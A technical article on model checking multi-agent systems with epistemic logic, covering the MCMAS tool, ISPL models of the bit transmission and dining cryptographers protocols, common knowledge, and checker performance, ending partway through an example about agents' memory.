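# Model checking multi-agent systems with epistemic logic, from MCMAS to neural agents

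## Model checking, interpreted systems and the knowledge operator

MCMAS is an open-source program for checking designs in which several agents act side by side, such as communication protocols, games or teams of vehicles. The user writes a model of the agents and a logical formula, and the program checks whether the model satisfies the formula. The formula can be about time (the message eventually arrives), knowledge (the sender knows that it has arrived) or strategy (two players together can force a win). A group around Alessio Lomuscio, a computer scientist now at Imperial College London, has developed the tool since the early 2000s. From 2018 the group also published tools for agents controlled by neural networks. Both lines of work use the vocabulary of model checking, and MCMAS also depends on a definition of knowledge that differs considerably from the everyday one.

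### Model checking and the growth of states

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a logical formula. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) set out the usual scheme in *MCMAS*, the main description of the tool. An engineer describes the system S as a transition system M, which consists of states and the steps between them, and writes the requirement as a formula φ. The checker then determines whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. A test covers one execution, whereas a model checker covers every execution of the model, including those nobody thought to try. When the formula fails, the checker can often return a counterexample, such as a run that ends in the violation, which engineers often find more useful than the verdict alone.

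A standard small example, also used in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015), has two trains on separate tracks, a tunnel with room for only one of them, and a controller with a signal. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and the signal is green or red, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Suppose that a train may stand still at any step, that the controller admits one waiting train at a time while the signal is green, and that the signal turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves. If both trains start away from the tunnel and the signal starts green, only 8 of the 18 combinations can be reached. The signal is green and the tunnel is empty in four of these, and the signal is red with exactly one train inside in the other four. Since none of the eight has both trains in the tunnel, this proves that the trains in this model never meet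 there.

With thirty trains the same description has about 4 × 10^14 combinations. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description, which is known as the state explosion problem. Reachable states are usually far fewer than possible ones, but their number grows too. *MCMAS*, a 2009 conference paper by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, counts both for a protocol that lets a table of cryptographers find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. Ten cryptographers give about 1.9 × 10^11 possible states and 33,792 reachable ones, while 18 give about 8 × 10^19 and 15 million. Much of the research in the field has tried to avoid listing states one by one, for example by using binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of Boolean functions that can represent very large sets of states. With such methods, checkers can handle some systems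 with 10^25 states or more.

### Formulas about time and strategy

Temporal logic supplies the language for requirements. CTL, or computation tree logic, treats the future as branching, and each of its temporal operators comes with a quantifier over paths: A for all paths, E for at least one. Write in1 for "train 1 is in the tunnel". The CTL formula

AG ¬(in1 ∧ in2)

then reads "on every path, at every step, it is not the case that both trains are in the tunnel", and it holds in the example.

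LTL, or linear temporal logic, has the same operators without the quantifiers. Raimondi explains in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* that its formulas apply to single paths. G(wait1 → F in1) means "always, if train 1 is waiting, then at some point it will be in the tunnel". A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do. This system does not satisfy the formula, because the controller can loop, admitting train 2 over and over while train 1 waits. The CTL formula AG EF in1 is true, however, since it requires only that from every reachable state some path leads train 1 into the tunnel. An engineer who wrote the CTL formula but meant the LTL one would therefore not discover that train 1 can wait forever.

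ATL, alternating-time temporal logic, replaces the path quantifiers with groups of agents. The formula

⟨⟨controller, train1⟩⟩ F in1

reads "the controller and train 1 together can bring it about that train 1 is at some point in the tunnel, whatever train 2 does". From the initial state this is true: the controller admits only train 1, and train 1 keeps moving. Neither can do it alone, because the controller can refuse train 1 and train 1 can stand still. CTL fits inside ATL, since "some path exists" amounts to "all the agents together can bring about". What an agent "can" do becomes delicate once agents have partial information, and the sensible reading then asks for a uniform strategy, one that picks the same action wherever the agent's local state is the same.

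### Interpreted systems

A plain transition system carries no record of which agent can see what. Interpreted systems add one. Several researchers developed the formalism independently, and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised it in their book *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). In the version behind MCMAS, each agent i has four components, and so does the environment, which counts as agent 0:

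- L_i, a finite set of local states. A local state is all the information the agent has at a moment. Train 1 has three of them: away, waiting, in the tunnel.
- Act_i, a finite set of actions, such as entering, leaving or standing still.
- P_i, the protocol, a function from each local state to the actions that the agent may take there. It always allows at least one action, and where it allows several the future branches.
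- τ_i, the evolution function, which takes the agent's own local state and the actions of everyone, and returns the agent's next local state.

The last two parts of the definition are a set I of initial global states and a labelling h that fixes which basic propositions, such as in1, hold in each global state. A global state is a tuple with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. At every step, all agents act at once, each within its protocol, and the evolution functions together determine the next global state. To find the reachable states, the checker starts from I, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this until it finds no new states.

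In this scheme, actions are public and local states are private, except for any environment variables the modeller makes visible. Train 1's next state can depend on what the controller does, but not directly on where train 2 is.

### The knowledge operators

Two global states are indistinguishable for agent i if i has the same local state in both, which logicians write s ~_i s′. The knowledge operator K follows from this alone:

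K_i φ is true in s if and only if φ is true in every reachable state s′ with s ~_i s′.

MCMAS computes the set of states where an agent knows φ by finding the states where φ fails, then ruling out every state that the agent cannot tell apart from at least one of them.

When train 1 is in the tunnel, two reachable states match its local state, one with train 2 away and one with train 2 waiting. Train 2 is outside the tunnel in both, so K_1 ¬in2 is true. When train 1 is waiting, three reachable states match its local state, and train 2 is in the tunnel in only one of them, so train 1 knows neither in2 nor ¬in2.

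The first result holds only because knowledge is evaluated over reachable states. The 18 combinations include some with both trains in the tunnel, and if those counted, train 1 would know nothing about train 2. Its knowledge therefore depends on the controller working correctly, which is an assumption of the model. If the real controller can fail and the model omits this, the formula is still true in the model but may be false of the real railway. The second result depends on what the modeller includes in the local state. If a train's local state included the colour of the signal, a waiting train would know at once whether the other was in the tunnel. MCMAS also defines knowledge using only an agent's current local state (observational semantics), whereas perfect recall would use its whole history of local states.

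Groups have three operators of their own. For a group Γ:

- E_Γ φ, "everybody in Γ knows φ", is true if K_i φ is true for each member.
- D_Γ φ, "φ is distributed knowledge in Γ", is true if φ holds in every reachable state that no member can tell apart from the present one. It is what the members would know if they pooled their local states.
- C_Γ φ, "φ is common knowledge in Γ", is true if φ holds in every state that a finite chain of indistinguishable states can reach, where each link may belong to a different member. This captures "everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows", and so on without end.

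(Readers who go to the handbook chapter by Lomuscio and Penczek should know that its condition for D, taken literally, is the condition for E. The 2015 tool paper has the right one.)

The controller and train 1 are enough to show the difference between distributed knowledge, what everybody knows and common knowledge. Suppose the signal is red, train 2 is in the tunnel and train 1 is waiting. The controller observes only the colour of the signal, so it knows that some train is inside but not which. Train 1 knows only that it is outside. Neither knows in2, but it follows from what they know together, so it is distributed knowledge between them. If train 1 is in the tunnel instead and train 2 is outside, both the controller and train 1 know that the tunnel is occupied, so everybody in the group knows it. It is not common knowledge, because the controller considers it possible that train 2 is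 the one inside, and in that case train 1 would not know that the tunnel was occupied.

### Knowledge as available information

Lomuscio and colleagues place their work in a tradition of "ascribing high-level attitudes" to autonomous systems in order to predict and specify what they do. Someone who has the whole model in view ascribes the knowledge from outside, so saying that the train knows something does not imply that it thinks it. The protocols in an MCMAS program depend on local states, and no agent consults a K formula before it acts.

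Some strong properties follow from the definition. What an agent knows is true, because the agent cannot rule out the actual state. An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q, since q holds in every state where both p and the implication hold. It knows every logical truth. It also knows what it knows and what it does not know, because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation and K_i φ has the same truth value in every state of an equivalence class. These principles make up the logic S5, the standard framework that grew out of work on knowledge by Hintikka and others in the 1960s and 1970s.

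Under this semantics, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, which is wrong as a description of people. People know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, and they accept axioms without knowing all the theorems. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience, and it also has practical consequences. If an agent's local state contains a large number, the agent "knows" its prime factors, because they are the same in every state where the number appears. Much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to find such factors. To verify a protocol of that sort, a modeller has to assume that encryption cannot be broken without the key, which is what a cryptographer would want to prove.

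The usual reply is that K represents the information available to an agent, not its reasoning. Raimondi concedes that this is "a very strong notion" of knowledge but defends it as appropriate for a range of uses, including security. Lomuscio and Penczek also speak of the information available to agents, and they mention weaker logics for belief and explicit knowledge as alternatives.

The reply seems right, but it supports claims of ignorance much more than claims of knowledge. If ¬K_i p is true, the agent cannot extract p from its local state, however clever it is. A designer wants this guarantee against an eavesdropper, and it holds so long as the real eavesdropper has no more information than the modelled one. K_i p is weaker than it sounds, because it means only that the local state settles p. The agent may never work p out or act on it. This gap is trivial for a train with three local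 states, since an engineer can write down the correct response to each. It is wider for an agent that has to do a long computation before it can use the information it has.

### The tool and the group behind it

Researchers first tried theorem provers on these questions, with little success on concrete systems, and turned to model checking for knowledge only at the end of the 1990s. Franco Raimondi and Lomuscio were among those who then built the tools. Their *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD'S*, written at King's College London, presented an algorithm for time and knowledge together. The 2015 paper dates the first open-source release of MCMAS to 2003, although Raimondi elsewhere gives 2004. The first documented release came in 2006, when both men were at University College London. Their paper *MCMAS* described a checker for knowledge, correct behaviour and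 strategy that did not yet produce counterexamples. A year later, Lomuscio and Penczek's *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (2007) still described MCMAS as being in its "experimental phase", along with MCK, the first checker of this kind. Lomuscio and Hongyang Qu at Imperial and Raimondi at University College London completely rebuilt MCMAS for the 2009 version. They reported that it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the prototype, and they added counterexamples and a graphical interface. Version 1.2.2 followed in March 2015, with faster algorithms and better support for uniform strategies.

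The Imperial group, apparently once called the VAS group, is now the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, led by Lomuscio. Its software includes MCMAS and two programs that verify neural networks, Venus and VeriNet. The current public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0, which the lab offers without a release date. In its *Software* list, the lab says it is "actively maintaining" MCMAS, but the graphical plug-in still requires Java 7, released in 2011, so maintenance probably means upkeep more than new features. New ideas have tended to go into separate programs, including experimental offshoots such as MCMAS-P, which the lab describes in *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* as a checker for systems with an unbounded number of agents. For neural agents, the lab has NSVerify, which accompanies a 2018 paper, and RNSVerify, which extended it to recurrent networks in 2019. Lomuscio traces his research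 from a 1999 doctorate in formal epistemic logic, through model checking and swarms, to multimodal and agentic AI since 2025.

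## The bit transmission protocol: what a sender can know over a faulty channel

In the bit transmission protocol, a Sender has to deliver one bit to a Receiver over a channel that may drop messages in either direction but never alters them. The Sender sends the bit at every step until it receives an acknowledgement. The Receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, then sends acknowledgements forever. The protocol is small enough to model check entirely by hand. Lomuscio and colleagues use it to introduce the MCMAS input language in their 2015 paper, and Imperial College London's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, has a tutorial on it.

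### The model in ISPL

MCMAS takes its models in ISPL, the Interpreted Systems Programming Language. An ISPL program has one block per agent, and each block lists the agent's variables, actions, protocol and evolution function. Variables can be Boolean, bounded integers or enumerations (lists of named values), and a local state is one combination of their values. The Sender has a variable `bit` with the values b0 and b1, and a Boolean variable `ack` that becomes true when an acknowledgement arrives. That gives it four local states. Its protocol takes three lines:

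```
bit=b0 and ack=false : {sb0};
bit=b1 and ack=false : {sb1};
ack=true : {nothing};
```

The condition on the local state comes before each colon, and the permitted actions come after it. The channel is the program's Environment agent, and its protocol permits the same four actions in every state: carrying the Sender's message only (S), the Receiver's only (R), both (SR) or neither (none). The model contains no probabilities, so the program is the same whether the channel loses one message in a thousand or nearly all of them.

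The evolution function lists changes of variables and the conditions for them. In slightly condensed form, the Sender's is:

```
ack=true if ack=false and Receiver.Action=sendack and
  (Environment.Action=SR or Environment.Action=R);
```

If the condition fails, the Sender's local state does not change. The Receiver has one variable, which can be empty, r0 or r1. It moves from empty to r0 when the Sender sends 0 and the channel performs S or SR, and likewise from empty to r1 when the Sender sends 1. The channel records its last action in a variable that the program does not make visible to the other agents.

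The sections after the agents describe the whole system. `Evaluation` defines the basic propositions, such as `bit0` (the Sender's bit is 0), `recbit` (the Receiver has the bit) and `recack` (the Sender has an acknowledgement). `InitStates` fixes every starting value except the bit, so there are two initial states. `Groups` names sets of agents, and here g1 contains the Sender and the Receiver. `Fairness` lists the conditions a path must meet to be considered. `Formulae` contains the requirements, where K(Sender, p) means "the Sender knows p" and GCK(g1, p) means "p is common knowledge in g1".

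Some conventions of the language can change a verdict without producing an error message. By default, the lines of an evolution function are alternatives, so if the conditions of several lines hold, only one takes effect and the checker tries each in turn. With the statement `Semantics=SingleAssignment` at the top, lines that change different variables take effect together. The manual includes a short program whose only formula is true under the default and false under the other setting. MCMAS also changes an integer that exceeds its declared range to fit within it, and checks for such overflows only on request. The bit program avoids both problems because it has no integers and each of its agents changes only one variable.

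### Six states and two kinds of ignorance

The four local states of the Sender, three of the Receiver and four of the channel allow 48 combinations. In the manual's sample run, MCMAS reports 18 reachable ones. Since neither agent can observe the channel's variable, it makes no difference to what they know about the bit, and without it only six states remain:

| State | Bit | Sender has an acknowledgement | Receiver has |
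|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | 0 | no | nothing |
| D0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| A0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| N1 | 1 | no | nothing |
| D1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The system moves from N0 to D0 when the channel performs S or SR, and from D0 to A0 when the channel performs R or SR. Otherwise the system stays where it is, and it never leaves A0. The states for bit 1 work the same way. So the channel's last action can only be none or R in N0, anything except R in D0, and any of the four actions in A0. That makes nine states for each bit, which accounts for the 18.

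The Sender sees the bit and whether it has received an acknowledgement, so it cannot tell N0 from D0, or N1 from D1. The Receiver sees only the last column of the table, so it cannot tell N0 from N1, D0 from A0, or D1 from A1.

### Computing what the agents know

One of the formulas in the 2015 paper is

AG((recack and bit0) → K(Sender, K(Receiver, bit0))).

The formula means that whenever the Sender has an acknowledgement and the bit is 0, the Sender knows that the Receiver knows that the bit is 0. MCMAS evaluates such a formula from the inside out.

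To compute K(Receiver, bit0), the model checker first collects the states where bit0 is false: N1, D1 and A1. It then adds every other state that the Receiver cannot tell from one of these. The only such state is N0, because the Receiver has received nothing in either N0 or N1. The complement of the resulting set is {D0, A0}, the two states in which the Receiver knows that the bit is 0.

The same procedure applies to the outer operator, this time for the Sender. K(Receiver, bit0) is false in N0, N1, D1 and A1. The Sender cannot tell D0 from N0, so D0 is added to this set, and K(Sender, K(Receiver, bit0)) is true only in the remaining state, A0. Since A0 is also the only state where recack and bit0 are both true, the whole formula holds.

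The formula justifies the Sender's decision to stop. Halpern and Moses (1990) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that protocol designers habitually reason that once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows the packet got through and can safely discard it. The same calculation explains why the Receiver never stops. To stop, it would need to know that an acknowledgement had arrived, but it cannot tell A0 from D0, so K(Receiver, recack) is false in all six states.

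Like the train's knowledge, both pieces of knowledge depend on assumptions in the model. If the channel could flip the bit, the Receiver could have a 0 when the true bit was 1, and K(Receiver, bit0) would hold nowhere. If the Receiver could send an acknowledgement before it had the bit, the Sender would learn nothing from one. The formula does not require an acknowledgement to arrive. It would be true even over a channel that never carried anything, because recack would always be false.

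### Why the acknowledgement does not produce common knowledge

The paper's other formula replaces the nested K operators with common knowledge:

AG((recack and bit0) → GCK(g1, bit0)).

The algorithm for common knowledge again starts from the states where bit0 is false. It then adds every state that the Sender or the Receiver cannot tell from a state already in the set, and it repeats this for as long as the new set differs from the old one. (Text copied from the 2015 paper can lose the stroke in the loop condition X ≠ Y. With X = Y the loop would normally never start.) The rounds go as follows:

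- Start: N1, D1, A1.
- Round 1 adds N0, which the Receiver cannot tell from N1.
- Round 2 adds D0, which the Sender cannot tell from N0.
- Round 3 adds A0, which the Receiver cannot tell from D0.
- Round 4 adds nothing, and the loop ends.

All six states are now in the set, so the complement is empty. The bit is not common knowledge in any state, and the formula is false.

Tracing the rounds in reverse shows why. In A0 the Receiver has to allow for D0, where all its acknowledgements have been lost. In D0 the Sender would have to allow for N0, where the bit has been lost. In N0 the Receiver would have to allow for N1, where the bit is 1. The Receiver in A0 knows that the bit is 0, but it does not know whether the Sender knows that the Receiver knows the bit.

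"Everybody knows that the bit is 0" is true in D0 and A0. "Everybody knows that everybody knows it" is true only in A0, and the third level is true in no state. An acknowledgement of the acknowledgement would make the third level possible, but the fourth would still be true in no state. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) cites Fischer and Immerman's result that in systems with finitely many local states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of levels of "everybody knows", which is three in this model.

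### Counterexamples to knowledge

A counterexample to a knowledge formula needs both a run and a state that the agent cannot rule out. MCMAS refutes K_i φ in a state s by picking any reachable state that looks the same as s to agent i but in which φ is false.

Suppose an engineer claims that the Sender knows about the delivery as soon as it happens:

AG((recbit and bit0) → K(Sender, K(Receiver, bit0))).

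This is false, and the counterexample has one step in time and two epistemic steps. The channel delivers the bit, taking the system from N0 to D0. The Sender cannot tell D0 from N0, and in N0 the Receiver cannot rule out N1. In the graphical interface, a black arrow labelled with everyone's actions represents a step in time, and a red arrow labelled with an agent or a group represents indistinguishability.

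A red arrow connects two situations that the agent cannot tell apart but needs to. It does not represent an event, so the system does not go back from D0 to N0, and the bit does not change from 0 to 1. This makes such counterexamples harder to read than ordinary ones, which show a sequence of actions that the design should prevent, but they help identify the observation the agent is missing, which here is an acknowledgement.

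### What the fairness condition rules out

The formulas so far concern what is true if an acknowledgement arrives. The manual also checks that the Sender eventually gets the knowledge it needs:

AF(K(Sender, K(Receiver, bit0) or K(Receiver, bit1))).

AF means "on every path, at some point". Without further assumptions the formula is false, since the channel's action may be "none" at every step. The program therefore has a fairness condition, `envworks`, which is true when the channel's last action was SR. MCMAS checks only paths on which this condition is true infinitely often. The formula holds on these paths because the first SR delivers the bit, if it has not already arrived, and a later one delivers an acknowledgement.

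The condition excludes a channel that never works, and also one that works for a long time and then fails permanently. It also excludes some working channels. If the channel alternates between S and R, both messages get through, but the path is excluded because SR never occurs. Two separate conditions, one for each direction, would exclude fewer paths and still make the formula true. An engineer should prefer this weaker assumption because MCMAS does not check that the real channel is fair.

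In their 2009 paper, Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi give the formula EF K(Sender, K(Receiver, bit0)), which needs no fairness condition. They read it as "at some point in the future the sender will know", which is stronger than the formula, since EF requires only that some path leads to such a point. The formula would be false in the program above, because MCMAS accepts a formula only if it is true in every initial state, and the bit is 1 in one of the two.

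### The general result

Under the fairness condition, a copy of the bit and an acknowledgement are both certain to arrive eventually. Common knowledge still does not follow, because the condition removes paths but no states. The channel can still behave fairly from each of the 18 states onward, so the chain from A0 to N1 remains.

Halpern and Moses proved that this holds beyond one small model, starting from the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither plans to attack unless a message arrives. General A proposes an attack at dawn, B confirms, A confirms the confirmation, and so on, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses show that under any correct protocol, the generals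 must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. They also show that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them; the generals therefore never attack.

The proof of the second claim removes messages one at a time. In any run where messages have arrived, some member of the group other than the recipient of the last message cannot tell the run from one in which that message was lost. If a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, so it must be common knowledge in both runs or in neither. Repeating the argument leads to a run in which no message arrived. The steps from A0 to D0 and from D0 to N0 apply this argument to two messages, removing first the acknowledgement and then the bit. Without either message, the Receiver cannot tell N0 from N1.

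A companion theorem covers the case closest to the fair channel, where every message eventually arrives but the delay has no limit. The same argument works because the last message might not have arrived yet. Both theorems apply to any definition of knowledge in which agents know only true things and what they know depends only on their own history. Perfect recall would therefore not produce common knowledge here, and neither would having the Sender count its attempts.

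Even a firm limit on delivery time may not be enough for common knowledge. In another example from Halpern and Moses, a message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both parties know this. The sender has to wait ε before it knows that the recipient has the message. The recipient cannot tell which delay occurred, so it has to wait another ε before it knows that the sender knows. Each further round of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another ε, so the message never becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues stress that this is true even if ε is a nanosecond. If the delay were always exactly ε, however, the message would be common knowledge after ε. The same would be true if the parties shared a clock and the message carried a time stamp.

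These cases all involve simultaneity, because a fact can become common knowledge only if the local states of everyone in the group change at the same moment. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) treats this condition as the essence of the problem. Real systems still coordinate, mostly because they need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about the messengers, the generals can have a communication protocol under which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too. The Sender in the bit transmission protocol needs only two levels of knowledge before it can stop.

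The theorem is also a useful check on a model. Because actions are public, a modeller can give the Sender a variable that becomes true when it sends the bit and the channel performs S or SR. The Sender's local state would then change in the same step as the Receiver's, and MCMAS would report that the bit is common knowledge from the moment of delivery. This would be true of the model, but a real sender cannot observe whether a faulty channel has delivered the bit.

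## The dining cryptographers: anonymity as a claim about knowledge

The agents in the bit transmission protocol only have to gain knowledge, but those in an anonymity protocol also have to stay ignorant of something. The usual example is a puzzle that the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and the waiter tells them that somebody has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of the three or the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The cryptographers want to find out whether the NSA paid, but if one of them paid, the other two should not learn who it was.

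### One round for three diners

Each pair of the three diners, Ann, Ben and Cora, tosses a coin that only those two can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each diner then announces whether the two coins are the same or different, but a diner who paid announces the opposite of the truth. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, one of the diners paid, and if it is even, the NSA did. This works because each coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out of the count and only a payer's reversed answer can make it odd.

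Suppose that the coin between Ann and Ben shows heads, the one between Ben and Cora tails, and the one between Cora and Ann heads. The announcements are then:

| Payer | Ann | Ben | Cora | Number of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | same | different | different | 2 |
| Ben | same | same | different | 1 |

When Ben is the payer, Ann can tell from the odd count that he or Cora paid, but she cannot see the coin between Ben and Cora. If it shows tails, Ben reversed his answer, and if it shows heads, Ben told the truth and Cora reversed hers. Both explanations fit everything Ann has seen and heard.

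### The requirement as a formula

In words, a diner who did not pay should learn either that no diner paid, or that another diner did without learning which. Lomuscio and colleagues write this as a formula for any number of diners. For Ann at a table of three it is

AG((announced ∧ ¬paid_Ann) → (K_Ann(¬paid_Ann ∧ ¬paid_Ben ∧ ¬paid_Cora) ∨ (K_Ann(paid_Ben ∨ paid_Cora) ∧ ¬K_Ann paid_Ben ∧ ¬K_Ann paid_Cora))),

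where "announced" is true once all three have spoken. The worked round satisfies it when Ben pays. Ann's local state is the same in the state where Ben paid and the hidden coin shows tails as in the state where Cora paid and it shows heads, so she knows neither paid_Ben nor paid_Cora.

Lomuscio and Penczek also require that, after an even count, it is common knowledge that no diner paid. Common knowledge was impossible with the faulty channel, but it is possible here because everyone hears the announcements at the same moment.

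The formula is weaker than everyday anonymity in three ways. First, it ignores probability. If the hidden coin landed heads 99 times in 100, Ann should be almost certain that Cora paid, but the formula would still be true because tails remains possible. (MCK, the other main checker for knowledge, has some support for probabilistic knowledge.) Second, at a table of twenty, the formula would hold even if Ann could narrow the payer down to two people. A stricter version would require that, whenever another diner paid, Ann considers it possible for each other diner i that i paid (¬K_Ann ¬paid_i). Third, the formula doesn't cover collusion. At a table of four, the payer's two neighbours between them see both of the payer's coins, so they can tell that the payer reversed the answer if they share what they saw. The payer's identity is distributed knowledge between them, and a designer concerned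 about collusion has to write the requirement with D instead of K.

### Why a temporal formula is not enough

Temporal logic alone cannot express even the weaker requirement. Suppose each starting state fixes the payer and the coins, and so determines everything that follows. A CTL or LTL formula is true of the system if it is true from every starting state, and what happens from one starting state does not depend on which others exist. Now suppose the coin between Ben and Cora is rigged to always land tails. This removes half of the starting states and leaves the rest unchanged, so every temporal formula that was true before is still true. But Ann now knows what the hidden coin shows and can tell whether Ben reversed his answer. Anonymity is lost without any temporal formula becoming false, so no temporal formula can express it.

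A workaround is to add propositions that describe each agent's local states and translate the knowledge operators into temporal formulas about them. MCTK, a checker built on the temporal model checker NuSMV, does this automatically. The tool then compares states while it computes the propositions.

### Authentication and secrecy

Other security requirements can be written in much the same way. *Epistemic Approaches to Security Protocol Verification* lists several, including coercion-resistance, which means that a voter cannot let a coercer know how she voted, even if she cooperates. *Automatic Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols* (Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio, 2009) presents a compiler for authentication protocols, in which two parties have to establish whom they are dealing with. The compiler translates protocols from CAPSL, an existing notation, into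 ISPL programs for MCMAS. It models each participant's part in a session as an agent and the intruder as the Environment, which intercepts every message, decrypts whatever it has the keys for, and sends any message it can build from the parts it has obtained.

A typical goal in CAPSL is that B is justified in believing that A holds the key. The compiler turns it into a formula of the form

AG(finished_B → K_B(an agent acting for B's partner holds the same key as B)).

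Some standards also require acknowledgement, which means that A must know that B knows that A holds a given value. This has the same two levels of knowledge as the Sender's formula in the bit transmission protocol. If one person takes part in several sessions at once, the compiler can treat her knowledge as the distributed knowledge of all the agents that represent her.

Lomuscio and colleagues describe secrecy as the requirement that no agent ever comes to know the secret fact, but the compiler gives the intruder an ordinary Boolean variable for each secret number. The variable is true when the intruder has obtained that number. This is the better choice because agents are logically omniscient under the K operator, so an intruder with an encrypted message in its local state would "know" the number inside without having the key.

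Boureanu and colleagues tested protocols from two public libraries with up to three agents in each role. The tool found an attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, a three-message exchange from 1978, in 19 seconds. Lomuscio and Penczek (2008), in *LDYIS*, had found a known flaw in the same protocol with another model of the intruder. In their model, the knowledge goals held unless the scenario included a corrupt insider. In the well-known attack of this kind, the insider forwards messages that another agent sent him, and the recipient ends up mistaken about whom he has been talking to. Boureanu and colleagues found no attack on five ISO protocols until they let the intruder break keys, and then all five failed at least one goal. Finding no attack rules out attacks only in the scenarios tried, because the general problem with unlimited sessions is undecidable. However, experience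 suggests that most attacks already appear with a few participants.

### Binary decision diagrams

With n diners, the coins can land in 2^n ways and there are n + 1 possible payers. That makes 32 starting states for three diners, 22 million for twenty and about 7 × 10^19 for sixty. MCMAS can check models this large because it stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams.

A binary decision diagram evaluates a Boolean function by testing its variables in a fixed order. Lomuscio and colleagues give the example ¬x1 ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3). A full decision tree for this function has 15 nodes, including the answers at the bottom. But if x1 is false, the function is true whatever the other variables are, so that branch shrinks to a single answer. Merging identical parts and removing tests that don't affect the result leaves five nodes (three tests and two answers). To store a set of states, the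 checker encodes each state as a row of Boolean values and builds the diagram of the function that is true for exactly the states in the set. Union, intersection and complement become "or", "and" and "not" on diagrams. For a given order of variables, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the checker can easily detect when another round of a computation has added nothing.

The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) has an example with three independent agents, each described by two variables of which exactly one is true. If each agent's two variables are adjacent in the order, the diagram has 11 nodes. If one variable from each agent comes first and the other three follow, it has 23, because the diagram must encode all three earlier values until it reaches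 their partners. With twenty agents, the same two orders would give 62 nodes and more than three million.

Good variable orders are hard to find in advance, so MCMAS starts from one of four orders and changes it as it runs, which itself takes time. In one of the 2015 tests, a puzzle about children who work out whether they have mud on their foreheads, the times for 100 children ranged from 385 to 736 seconds depending on the order.

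This representation suits knowledge well because the checker never has to list pairs of states that an agent cannot tell apart. To find where Ann does not know φ, MCMAS takes the diagram of the states where φ is false and deletes every variable outside her local state. Deleting a variable y from a function f gives a function that is true whenever f is true for at least one value of y. The result constrains only Ann's local state and allows any values for the other variables. Intersecting it with the reachable states gives all the states that Ann cannot tell from one where φ is false. If φ is paid_Ben, for instance, the starting set includes the state where the hidden coin shows heads and Cora paid. Deleting the coin and the other diners' payments adds the state where the coin shows tails and Ben paid.

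### How many diners a checker can handle

Lomuscio and colleagues used the anonymity formula to compare MCMAS with MCK and MCTK in 2015. They ran all three on a 2.3 GHz AMD Phenom processor with 8 GB of memory and stopped any run after 24 hours. The times are in seconds:

| Diners | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 74.655 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 47,937 | 34.790 |
| 30 | 1.476 | timeout | 2.946 |
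| 50 | 13.437 | timeout | 72.444 |
| 60 | 14.180 | timeout | timeout |

MCK needed more than 13 hours for twenty diners. MCTK took twelve times as long for twenty diners as for thirty, which suggests that running time depends heavily on luck with the variable order.

The same paper compares MCMAS with NuSMV on a purely temporal formula about the diners. (In the printed formula, every diner paid if the NSA did not; presumably it should be at least one diner.) With reordering on, NuSMV was faster for 100 diners, taking 118 seconds against 186. MCMAS was faster for 200, taking 841 seconds against 2,560, and it finished 250 when NuSMV timed out. Lomuscio and colleagues warn that these figures are not a comprehensive evaluation. They conclude only that MCMAS's performance is "broadly in line" with NuSMV's, and they expect NuSMV to be faster on other models.

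Newer tools have reportedly handled many more diners. The 2020 Petri net paper presents a checker called KPNer, which handled 1,200 diners in under 14 hours when the diners acted in parallel and 600 when they acted in a fixed sequence. For 36 diners in sequence, KPNer took about 4 seconds and MCMAS took 4.3 hours. In the same experiment, MCMAS finished with 32 and 36 diners but timed out with 30 and 34, which KPNer's developers attribute to MCMAS's reordering of variables. KPNer chooses the variable order only once, based on the model's structure.

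In 2015 MCMAS checked 60 diners in 14 seconds, and 60 diners have far more states than 36, so it would be wrong to conclude that MCMAS is thousands of times slower in general. The difference probably comes from how the programs describe the protocol, and perhaps also from the formulas and software versions. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), which uses the diners to compare two ways of translating knowledge claims about programs, gives another reason for caution, because the timings from its reimplementation of the older translation did not match the published ones.

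### What the observer remembers

All the runs in the 2015 comparison used observational semantics, in which an agent knows only what follows from its current local state. This can make a protocol appear to preserve anonymity when it does not.

Suppose the three diners meet again the next evening and reuse the coin tosses from the night before. The NSA paid on the first evening and Ben pays on the second, so the announcements are the two rows of the earlier table. Let Ann's local state contain her two coins, whether she paid, and the current evening's announcements. Her local state on the second evening is then the same as in the worked round. She has the same local state in another reachable state, where the hidden coin shows heads and Cora paid, so the anonymity formula is true.

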